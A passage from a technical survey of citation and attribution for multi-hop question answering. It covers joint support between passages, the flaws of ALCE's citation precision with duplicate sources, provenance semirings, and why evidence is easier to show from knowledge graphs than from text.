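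When false paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors, while the amount of text stayed about the same, GPT-3.5's answer F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when given four false paragraphs. Human readers had no difficulty with the altered texts. An older kind of distractor, which only repeats words from the question, had almost no effect on the language models tested.

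False chains are especially harmful to attribution because their documents are consistent with each other. For example, a system that wrongly answers 4,500 can cite two paragraphs that agree on the arena and the number of seats. A reader will notice the mistake only by going back to the question, which asked about home games.

False chains seem to mislead newer models less. For *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) rewrote the evidence for MuSiQue questions with invented entities and added false chains that branch off at different hops. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer to 59.1% of questions with the original gold passages and 50.9% with the invented entities. Adding the false chains lowered this to 47.7%, or to 44.3% in another of the paper's tables. The invented entities lowered the score more than the false chains did. The model scored zero without any passages, so it could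 no longer answer from memory. However, a language model wrote the new passages and may have introduced mistakes.

### Accuracy by number of hops

The tests below differ in their questions, evidence and scoring, so each row can be used to compare hop counts but not to rank the models. Scoring alone can make a large difference. On MuSiQue, *HyperProve*'s answers scored 71.6% when a language model judged them but 42.8% by exact match. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 date from before 2025.

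| Model and test | Evidence supplied | Score | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt | None, immediate answer | Accuracy | 60% | 34% | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt | None, immediate answer | Accuracy | 31% | 7% | Near chance |
| GPT-4, Greenblatt | None, immediate answer | Accuracy | 10% | 4% | Near chance |
| Llama-3.3-70B on MuSiQue, Zarrinkia and colleagues | Retrieved from the pooled paragraphs of 500 questions | Accuracy | 49% | 40% | 33% |
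| GPT-3.5 Turbo on *CRiT-QA*, Yun and colleagues | Rewritten gold passages and false chains | Exact match | 35% | 30% | 20% |

Scores fall with every added hop, but more slowly than they would if the steps were independent and equally reliable. Llama-3.3-70B scored 49% on two-hop questions. Under that assumption, it should score about 35% on three hops and 24% on four, but it scored 40% and 33%. The extra hops may be easier, or the longer questions may offer more ways to guess.

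Gemini 3 Pro deviates in the other direction. Its 60% on two hops would imply 46% on three, but it scored 34%. Without written steps, the model has to complete the whole chain internally, which probably gets harder as the chain gets longer.

The number of hops is also a crude measure of difficulty. MuSiQue's four-hop questions have three structures. Llama-3.3-70B scored 42% on the 60 questions with one structure, about as high as on three-hop questions, but only 17% on the 30 questions with the other two. In the chemistry test with gold passages, all eleven models failed on 8 one-hop questions, 21 two-hop, 15 three-hop and 29 four-hop questions.

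### A right answer with a wrong step

One question in Yun and colleagues' paper asks which county contains the birthplace of the racing driver Mark Dismore. A model was given a paragraph describing Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, and it correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked separately where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the only county the paragraph mentioned. The paragraph doesn't mention Dismore, so citing it would not show that the answer is right.

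Suppose another model wrongly gives Dismore's birthplace as Fortville, a town in the same county. It can cite an accurate page that places Fortville in Hancock County, and its final answer is still correct. But the page supports a step about the wrong town, and a reader who looks up Dismore's birthplace will find that the explanation is false.

Bhuiya and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions and their sub-questions. For 25% of the questions, the model answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong. This is the compositionality gap, measured here with documents supplied. For another 11%, it got the full question right but at least one sub-question wrong, and these cases made up about a fifth of its correct answers to full questions.

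Astaraki and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models that retrieved their own evidence. They looked only at questions that a model had failed without documents. The models answered 78% of these correctly when the search found some evidence for every hop, and still answered 49% correctly when it missed the evidence for at least one hop. In the second case, the retrieved text could not fully support the correct answers unless it contained other evidence that led to them.

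Post-hoc attribution can sometimes find support for a step the model guessed, such as a page confirming a correctly guessed birthplace. If the guess was wrong, there is normally no reliable page to find, and the system has to work out the chain of steps again to support an answer it already has.

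## When do partial snippets together support a claim?

Checking each cited passage separately doesn't work for an answer that needs joint support. To see why, it helps to define joint support formally.

### A definition of joint support

A set of premises entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation where all the premises are true. With ⊨ for "entails" and ⊭ for "does not entail", passages *A* and *B* jointly support a claim *c* when

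- *A*, *B* ⊨ *c*
- *A* ⊭ *c*
- *B* ⊭ *c*

In the Kinshasa example, *A* is document 2 (Kinshasa is the capital), *B* is document 4 (a coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004), and *c* is the claim that a coup took place in the capital on that date. If *A* and *B* are both true, *c* must be true, but neither document is enough alone. If the capital were Lubumbashi, *B* could still be true and *c* could be false. *A* would still be true if nothing had happened that day.

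A computer can run this test once someone has translated the sentences into formal logic. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) does this for human-written solutions to reasoning problems, in which each step cites the premises it relies on. One step concludes that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cites a premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but not a second premise that identifies him as a German politician. Neither premise alone entails the conclusion.

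People often left out a premise in this way. Of the 1,305 steps that the solver tested, 230 did not follow from the cited premises, but 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises in the problem. A language model translated the steps into logic, and translation mistakes may explain a few of the failures.

Ansari and Liza also had to exclude contradictory premises, because in formal logic a contradiction entails every claim. A citation checker needs a similar precaution when two cited pages disagree.

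### Why adding up scores fails

A simpler checker might score each passage against the claim and then add the scores, average them or take the highest. If it is strict, it gives documents 2 and 4 zero each, so the combined score is zero by any of these methods, the same as for two irrelevant pages.

Partial credit does not show whether passages together support a claim. Suppose the checker gives half a point to any passage that supplies part of what the claim needs. Documents 2 and 4 then total one point, but so do two news reports of the Kinshasa coup, although neither report identifies the capital. No formula can distinguish the two pairs from the scores alone, because the scores measure how much each passage contributes but not whether the passages contribute different things.

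Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, measured how badly such formulas do even when people make every individual judgment. Each example has four captions, written by different people for the same photograph, and one further sentence. Annotators judged whether the captions together entail the sentence, contradict it or do neither. For 1,000 examples, annotators also judged each caption separately.

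A majority vote over the four separate judgments gave the correct joint label for only 34.6% of examples. A better voting rule reached 41.7%, about what a checker would score by always answering "contradicts", the most common label. In one example, four captions describe football players, and one of them mentions a defensive player waiting for the snap. The four captions together entail that a team is waiting, though no single caption does.

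In 21.8% of the examples, none of the four separate judgments matched the joint one. This is an upper limit on how often the captions support the sentence only in combination, because it also includes examples where they jointly contradict the sentence.

Another approach is to split the claim into small parts and look for a passage that supports each one. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested this on single-premise examples, treating a claim as entailed if the premise entailed all of its parts. All six language models did worse this way than when they judged the whole claim.

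A claim such as "Stanley Kubrick was American and Elio Petri was Italian" can be split between passages, because a different page can support each half. This doesn't work for "a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo", because neither document states that a coup took place in the capital. Someone would have to add Kinshasa to the claim before splitting it.

Splitting a claim can also lose the connection between its parts. The claim about the German politician breaks into "someone was a German politician" and "someone belonged to both parliaments". Pages about two different people could each support one part without together supporting the claim.

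### Finding a minimal supporting set

Documents 2 and 4 form a minimal supporting set because removing either one leaves the claim unsupported. If the system also cites a document about Congolese music, the set of three still supports the claim but is no longer minimal.

A checker may have to test many combinations of passages to find every minimal set. Each of *n* passages is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2^*n* − 1 non-empty sets. That makes 1,023 sets for HotpotQA's ten paragraphs and 1,048,575 for MuSiQue's twenty.

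Finding the smallest set of passages that together fully support a claim is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, reduced the work by checking single passages first, then pairs, triples and so on. Their method combines only passages that partly support the claim, and stops at the first size where it finds a complete set.

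Their method returns only the smallest sets, which is enough for a system that needs one good set of citations. But suppose page *C* states the whole answer, while *A* and *B* support it only together. Both {*C*} and {*A*, *B*} are minimal, since no page can be removed from either without losing support, yet the method returns only {*C*} because it is smaller. A checker using this result as its answer key would wrongly reject a system that cited *A* and *B*.

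Chain questions also cause a problem for Li and colleagues' definition of partial support, under which evidence partly supports a claim if it entails part of the claim. Document 2 does not mention a coup, so a strict judge could decide that it supports no part of the claim and discard it before trying it with document 4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that partial support is hard to define and that it was the hardest label for their language model to predict.

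Using PaLM 2, a Google language model, the method exactly matched one of the human-selected sets for 64% of claims in WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Asking the model directly for a minimal set achieved 46%. However, this result provides little evidence about joint support, because the smallest human-selected set averaged 1.31 sentences, which means at least about two-thirds of the claims needed just one sentence.

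A claim can also have many valid minimal sets. If ten pages name the capital and ten others report the date of the coup, there are 100 minimal pairs. Li and colleagues observe that people are good at finding one plausible set but rarely find them all, and that different annotators choose different sets. Several datasets combine the annotators' choices into one gold set, which is usually no longer minimal. A system that cites one complete pair then gets low recall because it omits pages the reader doesn't need. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system's citations with each human-selected set separately and using the best match.

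These methods also assume that adding a passage never cancels support. This is true in formal logic, but ordinary readers do change their minds when they learn more. In an example from Srikanth and Rudinger, people sitting around a rectangular table might be having a work meeting, but this is much less likely if the people are toddlers.

### The premises nobody writes down

Joining two snippets usually requires a premise that neither contains, and that premise can be false. In each row below, both snippets were accurate when written, but the conclusion is wrong.

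| Unstated premise | First snippet | Second snippet | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both snippets mean the same Springfield | Springfield is the capital of Illinois | A tornado hit Springfield on 1 June 2011 | A tornado hit the capital of Illinois on 1 June 2011 |
| Both facts hold at the same time | A 1985 atlas: Lagos is the capital of Nigeria | A guesthouse collapsed in Lagos in September 2014 | A guesthouse collapsed in the capital of Nigeria in September 2014 |
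| A country's government sits in its capital | The Dutch government sits in The Hague | The International Court of Justice sits in The Hague | The International Court of Justice sits in the Dutch capital |

The tornado hit Springfield, Massachusetts. Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, and the Dutch capital is Amsterdam.

The Kinshasa answer depends on similar premises. Both documents must mean the same Kinshasa, and the city must have been the capital in March 2004. Both premises are true, but a checker that only looks for a shared name would also accept the examples in the table.

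Lai and colleagues' annotators could match entities more easily because they knew that all four captions described one photograph. They could safely assume that "two men in tan coats" and "two senior citizens" were the same people. Separate web pages may not describe the same entities.

A checker must take similar care with dates. Rashkin and colleagues specify the time at which a reader interprets a statement, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true at some times and false at others. But sources have dates too, and the checker has to work out whether facts from different dates can be combined.

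Background knowledge is the hardest of these premises to notice. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) gives the example of inferring "Some men are playing a sport" from "A soccer game with multiple males playing". This inference requires the premise that soccer is a sport. It also assumes that the males are men, not boys, which is easy to overlook.

The *Lord of the Rings* example has a similar gap. The source specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film, so adding up the running times also assumes that the other two figures are for theatrical editions.

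### How much may a checker assume?

The formal definition can include the checker's background knowledge, *K*. Joint support then means that *A*, *B*, *K* ⊨ *c*, while *A*, *K* ⊭ *c* and *B*, *K* ⊭ *c*. Document 2 is unnecessary if *K* includes the fact that Kinshasa is the capital, but if *K* is empty, even "soccer is a sport" needs a source.

Researchers have set very different limits on *K*. Lai and colleagues told annotators to accept a sentence that was "very probably" true of the scene, even if it added details that the captions left out. By this standard, an omission can count as evidence. In one example, four captions describe a couple eating ice cream in a park, but the correct label for "A shirtless man sitting" is "contradicts", because somebody would probably have mentioned a shirtless man.

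That is too generous for citations, though it may be reasonable for photographs. A page can fail to mention a coup for many reasons. Rashkin and colleagues' rule, which allows nothing beyond what the text conveys, is safer. But even they note that a reader needs some cultural knowledge, such as that George is usually a man's name, to connect "his debut solo album" with George Harrison.

A workable compromise is to let the checker supply word meanings, arithmetic and widely known general facts, but not facts about the particular people, places and events in the question. Readers need the citations to establish those facts. Under this rule, document 2 is still necessary even if the checker knows the capital. Some cases will be borderline, such as whether a page has to state that the United States is a country. The rule is harder to enforce with automatic judges, because a language model may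 use a fact from its training without any sign of it.

### The ALCE tests

Gao and colleagues turned the idea of joint support into two automatic scores for ALCE, their benchmark for text with citations. Both scores use an entailment model, φ. For a text *P* and a statement *s*, φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the model judges that *P* entails *s*, and 0 otherwise. A statement is usually one sentence, and *C* is the list of passages it cites. The scores work as follows.

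- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the passages in *C* joined into one text. Otherwise it is 0. The recall of a response is the average over its statements.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a cited passage *p* if the statement's recall is 1 and *p* is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. The precision of a response is the average over its citations.
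- A passage *p* is **irrelevant** if φ(*p*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *p*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support the statement without it.

If φ makes no mistakes, the tests handle the basic Kinshasa case correctly. Documents 2 and 4 together entail the claim, so recall is 1. Neither is enough alone, but removing either one leaves the claim unsupported, so neither counts as irrelevant and precision is 1.

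If the system cites only document 4, recall is 0. Precision is also 0, even though document 4 is relevant and necessary. A low ALCE precision can therefore mean that a citation is missing rather than that the system cited something useless.

### When a duplicate lowers the score

Suppose the system cites two pages, *A*₁ and *A*₂, that both name Kinshasa as the capital, along with the page *B* that reports the coup. Recall is 1 because the three pages together entail the claim. Precision depends on the following checks.

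| Passage | Enough alone? | Are the other two enough? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ | No | Yes | 0 |
| *A*₂ | No | Yes | 0 |
| *B* | No | No | 1 |

Average precision is one third. The test marks both copies as irrelevant because either could be removed, but removing both would leave the claim unsupported. With two copies of each page, the test would mark every citation as irrelevant, and precision would be 0 while recall stayed at 1. This can't happen in ALCE, which allows at most three citations per statement, but it could if someone applied the formula to longer lists.

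Duplicates do not cause this problem for single-hop questions, because each copy is enough alone. Neither is irrelevant, and precision is 1.

Gao and colleagues wanted to allow redundant citations, because writers often use them for credibility and readers may appreciate them for important claims such as medical advice. But the formula allows a redundant passage only if it supports the whole statement alone, so it allows none when passages support a statement only jointly. They note that ALCE's questions don't cover multi-hop reasoning, so their experiments weren't designed to reveal this problem.

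### Possible repairs

In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that ALCE can penalize duplicates and proposed a different test. A citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if some set of the other citations supports the statement only once it is added. Adding either *A*₁ or *A*₂ to {*B*} meets this condition, as does adding *B* to {*A*₁}, so all three citations are relevant and precision is 1.

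Qian and colleagues say in their explanation that the other citations must not already support the statement, but they leave this requirement out of their formula. Without this essential requirement, a page about Congolese music would count as relevant, because adding the page to *A*₁ and *B* gives a set that supports the claim.

Under the requirement, a citation is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal supporting set, if adding passages never cancels support. Testing this may mean trying every non-empty combination of citations, but three citations have only seven.

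Li and colleagues' best-match comparison gives a third result. It finds the minimal set most similar to the citations and calculates the share of citations in that set. For *A*₁, *A*₂ and *B*, the best match is a pair, so precision is two thirds. The next table compares the three rules, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and the answer key contains every minimal set.

| Citations | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | Li and colleagues, best match |
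|---|---|---|---|
| One page for each hop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus an unrelated page | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, plus a copy of one page | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two copies of each page | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

ALCE penalizes a useful duplicate more than an unrelated page, which is hard to justify. The choice between the other two rules depends on whether extra confirmation is worth the reader's time. Qian and colleagues make the same point about concise and comprehensive citations and report scores under both ALCE's rule and their own.

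The choice of rule can change which model looks best. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, Llama-3-8B had a precision of 64.8% under ALCE's rule, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 51.9%. Under Qian and colleagues' rule, the two were almost equal, at 67.5% and 67.6%. Duplicates may not explain the whole change, because the rules can also give different results when the entailment model accepts some of the citations but rejects the full list.

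The new rule still rejects some pages that confirm part of a claim. Suppose a page dates the Kinshasa coup only to March 2004. It agrees with document 4 but can't replace it, so it belongs to no minimal set. A rule that Nelson Liu and colleagues used with human annotators in 2023 would accept this page. Their rule accepts every partially supporting passage when the full set supports the statement but no single passage does.

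That rule also accepts both duplicates, but it needs a judge that can recognize partial support. Gao and colleagues tried ChatGPT for this and got poor results. According to their human annotators, about a third of the citations ALCE marked as irrelevant were relevant.

### Judges that learned from single premises

All these rules depend on a judge that can combine passages. ALCE's entailment model learned mostly from examples that pair one short premise with one claim. Many come from SNLI, a collection of over 570,000 such pairs based on photo captions. According to Lai and colleagues, SNLI often requires little more than recognizing a synonym, a more general word or a repeated phrase. A model can do well on such examples without learning to link a name across passages.

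Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, tried the two obvious ways of applying an entailment model to several sentences. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score misses support that depends on several sentences together. Joining all the sentences into one text gives the model every fact, but irrelevant sentences can skew its judgment. In their example, two of four sentences together establish that Facebook began in Cambridge, but another mentions Silicon Valley, which could lead the model to choose that answer instead.

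They compared both methods on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options. Keeping the highest score gave 47.6% accuracy, joining the sentences gave 42.6%, and their own system, Multee, reached 55.8%. Multee uses an entailment model to estimate how relevant each sentence is, then combines the model's internal representations of the sentences, giving more weight to the relevant ones. It therefore combines information before making a judgment, whereas the highest-score method judges each sentence separately.

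Training on single-premise pairs still helped, since Multee's accuracy fell to 42.2% without it. But Multee had trouble when the relevant sentences were far apart in a passage. It tended to focus on one and miss the other, and a multi-hop answer can fail for this reason.

Lai and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained three types of model on SNLI alone and tested them on examples with four captions. Accuracy was 53% to 56%. When the captions neither entailed nor contradicted the hypothesis, the models labeled only 8% to 22% of cases correctly. In citation checking, labeling such a case as entailment means accepting incomplete evidence.

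Further training on 8,000 four-caption examples raised accuracy to 60–64%. Training on those examples alone did no better overall than training on SNLI, probably because there were too few of them. So single-premise training is a useful start, but models also need training on combining premises.

More recent work supports this. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied claims that language models had written from supplied documents. When the models were answering questions, 49% of their supported claims relied on two or more connected facts, which could all be in one document. The figure was 29% in the artificial training data for MiniCheck, a leading fact checker.

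Lei and colleagues therefore created harder training examples, partly by turning HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions and answers into claims. To make unsupported examples from HotpotQA, they had a language model delete a necessary connection from the document. The new data improved their checker, but the checker still often accepted claims after they removed a necessary sentence.

The checker also divides a long document into chunks of about 400 or 550 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each chunk separately and keeps the highest score. If one chunk names the capital and another reports the coup, no score is based on both facts, and better training can't fix this. ALCE avoids the problem by joining a few short passages, but this is harder when a system cites whole web pages.

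In *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a leader model instead splits a question into smaller searches, and separate models each read one page and decide whether it is relevant to the search that found it. The leader then judges whether the relevant pages together support an answer. No single page has to support the whole claim, but if a reading model wrongly rejects document 2, the leader never receives it and can't establish the answer from document 4 alone.

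## Why is support easier to show for knowledge-graph questions?

All of these checks need a person or a model to read passages and decide whether they fit together. With a knowledge graph, people or programs do most of that interpretation earlier, when they enter the facts. Once the question is written as a query, a program can find the answer and its evidence at the same time.

### The Kinshasa question as a query

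A triple relates only two things, so a coup with a place and a date needs its own entry, here called Event 1. The sentence in document 4 then becomes three triples, and document 2 supplies a fourth. The question becomes four patterns, with question marks for the values to fill in.

| Label | Pattern in the query | Matching triple |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | (?city, capital of, DR Congo) | (Kinshasa, capital of, DR Congo) |
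| *k* | (?event, type, coup) | (Event 1, type, coup) |
| *p* | (?event, place, ?city) | (Event 1, place, Kinshasa) |
| *d* | (?event, date, ?date) | (Event 1, date, 28 March 2004) |

A program looks for values that make every pattern match a triple in the graph. Here ?city is Kinshasa, ?event is Event 1 and ?date is 28 March 2004. SPARQL, the standard language for such queries, can return all three values, not just the date. Substituting them into the patterns gives the exact triples used. Hu and colleagues rely on this to generate a citation benchmark from a graph, treating the triples matched by a query as the supporting evidence.

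Answering the question therefore also produces the evidence set. To check it, a program confirms that each cited triple is in the graph and that the triples fill all four patterns with consistent values. If a system cites only the three triples about the coup, the pattern for the capital has no match, so the program can detect the gap automatically. With document 4, the hard part is noticing that a premise is missing and that the document is therefore not enough on its own.

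### Sums and products

Database researchers had a theory of how data support a query's answer long before chat assistants cited web pages. The theory applies to knowledge graphs because a collection of triples is in effect a table with three columns.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two ways of tracing a query result. Where-provenance is the source location from which the query extracted a value, while why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists. For the Kinshasa query, the where-provenance of the date is triple *d* alone, but the why-provenance includes all four triples. Searching documents for the answer string is like tracing only where-provenance.

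Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, call a set of records a witness if it is enough to guarantee that a result appears. In their example, a query asks for travel agencies that offer boat tours. The agency BayTours has two, so its own record together with either tour record is a witness. An older method, called lineage, puts all three records in one set, which doesn't show that either tour record would be enough. Why-provenance keeps the two pairs separate. Gold labels that merge several annotators' evidence have the same defect as lineage.

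Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turn these sets into algebra. Each record has a label, and the database computes an expression along with the answer. It multiplies the labels of records that the query joins, and adds the products if there are several ways to reach the same result. Green and Tannen, in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, call these two uses of data joint and alternative. The expression for the Kinshasa answer is a single product:

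*c* × *k* × *p* × *d*

Now suppose that the data comes from two graphs, both of which list Kinshasa as the capital. With *c*′ for the second copy, the expression becomes

(*c* + *c*′) × *k* × *p* × *d* = *c* × *k* × *p* × *d* + *c*′ × *k* × *p* × *d*

Each product on the right is a minimal supporting set. ALCE's precision rule would reject both copies, but the expression shows that each belongs to a complete set. If the fact labeled *c* is wrong, replacing *c* with 0 and every other label with 1 gives (0 + 1) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so one way of deriving the answer remains. If both copies are wrong, the total is 0 and the answer has no support.

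The products are not always minimal. Cheney and colleagues give an example in which a redundantly written query produces *t*² + *t* × *t*′, while a simpler query for the same result produces only *t*. To get the minimal sets, a program ignores repeated factors and discards any set that contains a smaller one. This leaves {*t*} for both queries. Buneman and colleagues proved that equivalent queries have the same minimal sets, so the evidence doesn't depend on how the query is written.

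Finding these sets also takes much less work than with text, because a database can work out the relevant combinations from the query's structure instead of testing them all.

This algebra covers queries that select, join and combine facts, but not questions that depend on something being absent. To show that a coup was the *first* in Kinshasa, a system needs evidence that there was no earlier one. No product of triples can establish that unless the graph is known to be complete.

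### Where the advantage comes from

Evidence is easier to show for knowledge-graph questions because graphs have fixed identifiers and explicit relations, and because the query is formal. A graph question can still have as many hops as a text question, and each extra hop adds at least one triple that the answer needs.

In Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers edit, the painter Artemisia Gentileschi has the identifier Q212657 and Rome has Q220. The actress Anne Hathaway and Shakespeare's wife of the same name have different identifiers, so a program can't join facts about the two women just because their names match.

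This prevents some of the false conclusions that come from joining accurate snippets of text. The two Springfields have separate entries, so a tornado in Massachusetts can't be attached to the capital of Illinois. "Capital" and "seat of government" are different relations, so The Hague isn't mistaken for the capital of the Netherlands. Outdated facts are harder to rule out, because a bare triple doesn't include a date. For example, the triple (Lagos, capital of, Nigeria) was true only until 1991. Wikidata lets editors add start and end dates, but they help only if someone has entered them and the query uses them.

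Someone still had to interpret the source and decide which Springfield it meant before entering the triple, but every later query can reuse that decision.

### Translating the question

Most people ask questions in ordinary language, which a system must translate into a query. Suppose it confuses the DR Congo with the Republic of the Congo, whose capital is Brazzaville. The query may then return the date of a coup in Brazzaville, with a complete set of matching triples. Provenance shows that the triples support the query's result, but not that the query means the same as the question. A careful reader could still catch the mistake, because one of the cited triples names the wrong country.

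*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) classifies the errors that language models make in this translation. Some queries are invalid, some return nothing, and some return the wrong entities. Qwen 2.5 32B consistently wrote invalid queries or broke the required output format, while Mistral-Large rarely did. Invalid queries and empty results show that something went wrong, but a valid query that returns the wrong entities is more dangerous because its answer comes with evidence that passes every mechanical check.

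### Missing facts and missing sources

Graphs are also incomplete. If no triple places Event 1 in Kinshasa, the query returns nothing, even though the coup happened. This failure is fairly safe because the system gives no unsupported answer. A missing triple is less safe when the question asks for the first or largest of something, because it can change the answer undetectably.

A knowledge graph can make it easy to show that an answer follows from a set of triples but still leave the reader unable to check the triples themselves, because it may not show where they came from. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, points out that a triple has no bibliographic details of its own, such as an author or a title. Citing "Wikidata" as a whole lumps together millions of independent assertions. One triple may come from a scientific paper, another from an expert curator, and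 a third from an automatic inference. Some formats store the origin of each triple, but Silvello notes that systems built on language models don't yet use them.

Some of the triples are false. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) examined the small sets of triples that a system selects for questions from the WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) collections. It estimates an error rate of 1.7%, or 4.2% when GPT-5 supplies the labels. An automatic check against outside evidence did little to find the errors. It could judge only 451 of 17,881 mentions of facts, including 2 of the 32 mentions of confirmed errors. It flagged both of those, but across the denser sets of triples its scores separated errors from true facts barely better than chance.

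### Errors in the question sets

Graph benchmarks contain many errors, even though a program can run the queries and compare the results with the listed answers. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked over 1,000 questions and answers from 16 graph datasets by hand and judged an average of only 57% correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ, which about 30 recent papers had used to test their systems. The samples were small, with 60 questions for most datasets, but the error rates are too high for sampling error to explain.

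Some answers in WebQSP and CWQ are wrong. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", WebQSP gives "2005". Other answer lists are incomplete or out of date. One names Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, though he left office in 2016. Both datasets use Freebase, which Google shut down that year, so their answers don't reflect later events. An outdated answer may still follow from the triples in the old graph.

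Multi-hop questions can also be badly posed. One dataset includes a question asking which American university alumnus has the same nationality as the creator of the sculpture *Kryptos*. The sculptor is American, so a huge number of people qualify. FreeBaseQA scored best in the audit, at 98.7%, but its questions are so simple that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without using the graph.

Zhang and colleagues then built a replacement that uses formal queries. A language model explores part of Wikidata, writes a question, picks out a minimal set of supporting triples and writes a SPARQL query. A program runs the query and accepts the question if the results match the proposed answer. Of 300 questions sampled from the resulting 10,787, 96% were factually accurate. Running the query can catch an answer that doesn't follow from the graph, but it can't detect a false triple and may not reveal that a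 question means something different from its query.

### Language models that cite triples

Many systems retrieve some triples and have a language model write the answer from them instead of running a query, so the model has to choose which triples to cite.

*Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduced KaLMA, a benchmark for this task. Its 1,085 entries are questions about people's lives, and each has a "minimum knowledge set" of Wikidata triples, 6.8 on average. Scoring requires no attribution judge because a program compares each citation with the stored triples.

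- **Correctness** is the share of citations that exactly match a triple that the system retrieved.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are correct and belong to the minimum set.
- **Citation recall** is the share of the minimum set that the answer correctly cites.

GPT-4 scored 97.6% for correctness, 36.0% for precision and 43.6% for recall. It almost always cited real triples, but most of them were outside the minimum set, and it missed more than half of that set. LLaMA-7B, an earlier and weaker model, scored 70.2%, 7.7% and 41.1% on the same measures. Exact matching makes invented citations easy to catch, but it doesn't help a model choose the right evidence.

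The minimum sets partly explain the low scores. The questions are broad. One is about the careers, mentors and students of the biologists Oscar and Richard Hertwig, and its set includes one triple that lists Ernst Haeckel as Oscar's doctoral advisor and another that lists Oscar as Haeckel's student. A system that cites only the advisor triple loses recall, though a reader hardly needs both. People who rated a sample of the sets for relevance gave an average of 0.84 out of 1 for specifically worded questions and 0.73 for more natural ones. A triple outside the set could also be good evidence for something the answer mentions.

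Another KaLMA score, alignment, does need an entailment model, because it compares triples with written sentences. For each citation separately, the model judges whether the sentence entails the triple, whereas the usual test is whether the evidence entails the sentence. Suppose an answer states that Oscar Hertwig, a student of Haeckel, won a Nobel Prize, and cites only the triple about Haeckel. The sentence entails that triple, so alignment is perfect, but the citation doesn't support the claim about the prize. In the graph, he is only a nominee. GPT-4's alignment of 92.0% is therefore not evidence that its citations jointly support its sentences.

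Li, Cao and colleagues also tested incomplete graphs. They told models to write [NA] wherever a statement needed a fact that the graph lacked. In one example, an answer about Artemisia Gentileschi cites triples for her birthplace and occupation but has [NA] after her date of birth. Citation recall fell from 57.1% with no necessary triples removed to 42.5%, 31.4% and 20.4% with one, two and three removed. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since a model can't cite a missing triple. But the models marked only about 15% of the missing facts, so readers rarely learned where evidence was missing.

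Models can also reason badly from triples that contain everything they need. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models had an average F1 of 0.604 (out of 1) when given only the chain of triples leading to the answer. The average fell to 0.578 when they were also given triples around the chain. A program that runs a correct query over the same triples doesn't make such mistakes.

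### Graphs extracted from text

Some systems use a language model to extract their graph's triples from documents, and these graphs lack some of the advantages of a curated one. *MEGRAG* (2026) points out that sentences preserve aliases, indications of time, negation and comparisons, while extracted triples record only compact relations. A model could turn "Lagos was the capital of Nigeria until 1991" into (Lagos, capital of, Nigeria). Any query that used this triple would return it as matching evidence, and the reader could not tell that the date was missing.

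Nguyen Phu and colleagues reduce this problem by storing whole factual statements, each linked to everything it mentions and to its source document. *MEGRAG* links each triple to its source passage. Both designs let a reader check the original wording, but the reader then has to interpret text again.

That check is itself an entailment judgment. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) had language models generate triples from their stored knowledge, then used another model to compare each triple with up to ten passages. Of the seven judge models they tried, the one they chose agreed with people 83% of the time on whether the passages supported a triple, contradicted it or did neither. A single triple is about the simplest claim to judge, so 83% agreement is not very reassuring for longer claims.

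Extraction can also miss connections. Zarrinkia and colleagues tested a system that follows links through its graph. As it does so, their method also adds entities that merely appear in the same piece of text, to recover related ones that the graph doesn't connect.

The query-style prompt described earlier only resembles a graph query, because no program runs the query. On average, 87% of the small model's queries and 93% of the larger model's were valid in form. The prompt still raised the larger model's accuracy on MuSiQue from 35.2% to 43.8%, so breaking the question into patterns is useful. But it doesn't guarantee a set of evidence, because the model can skip a pattern or fill it with something the text doesn't support.

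### Has anyone compared text and graphs directly?

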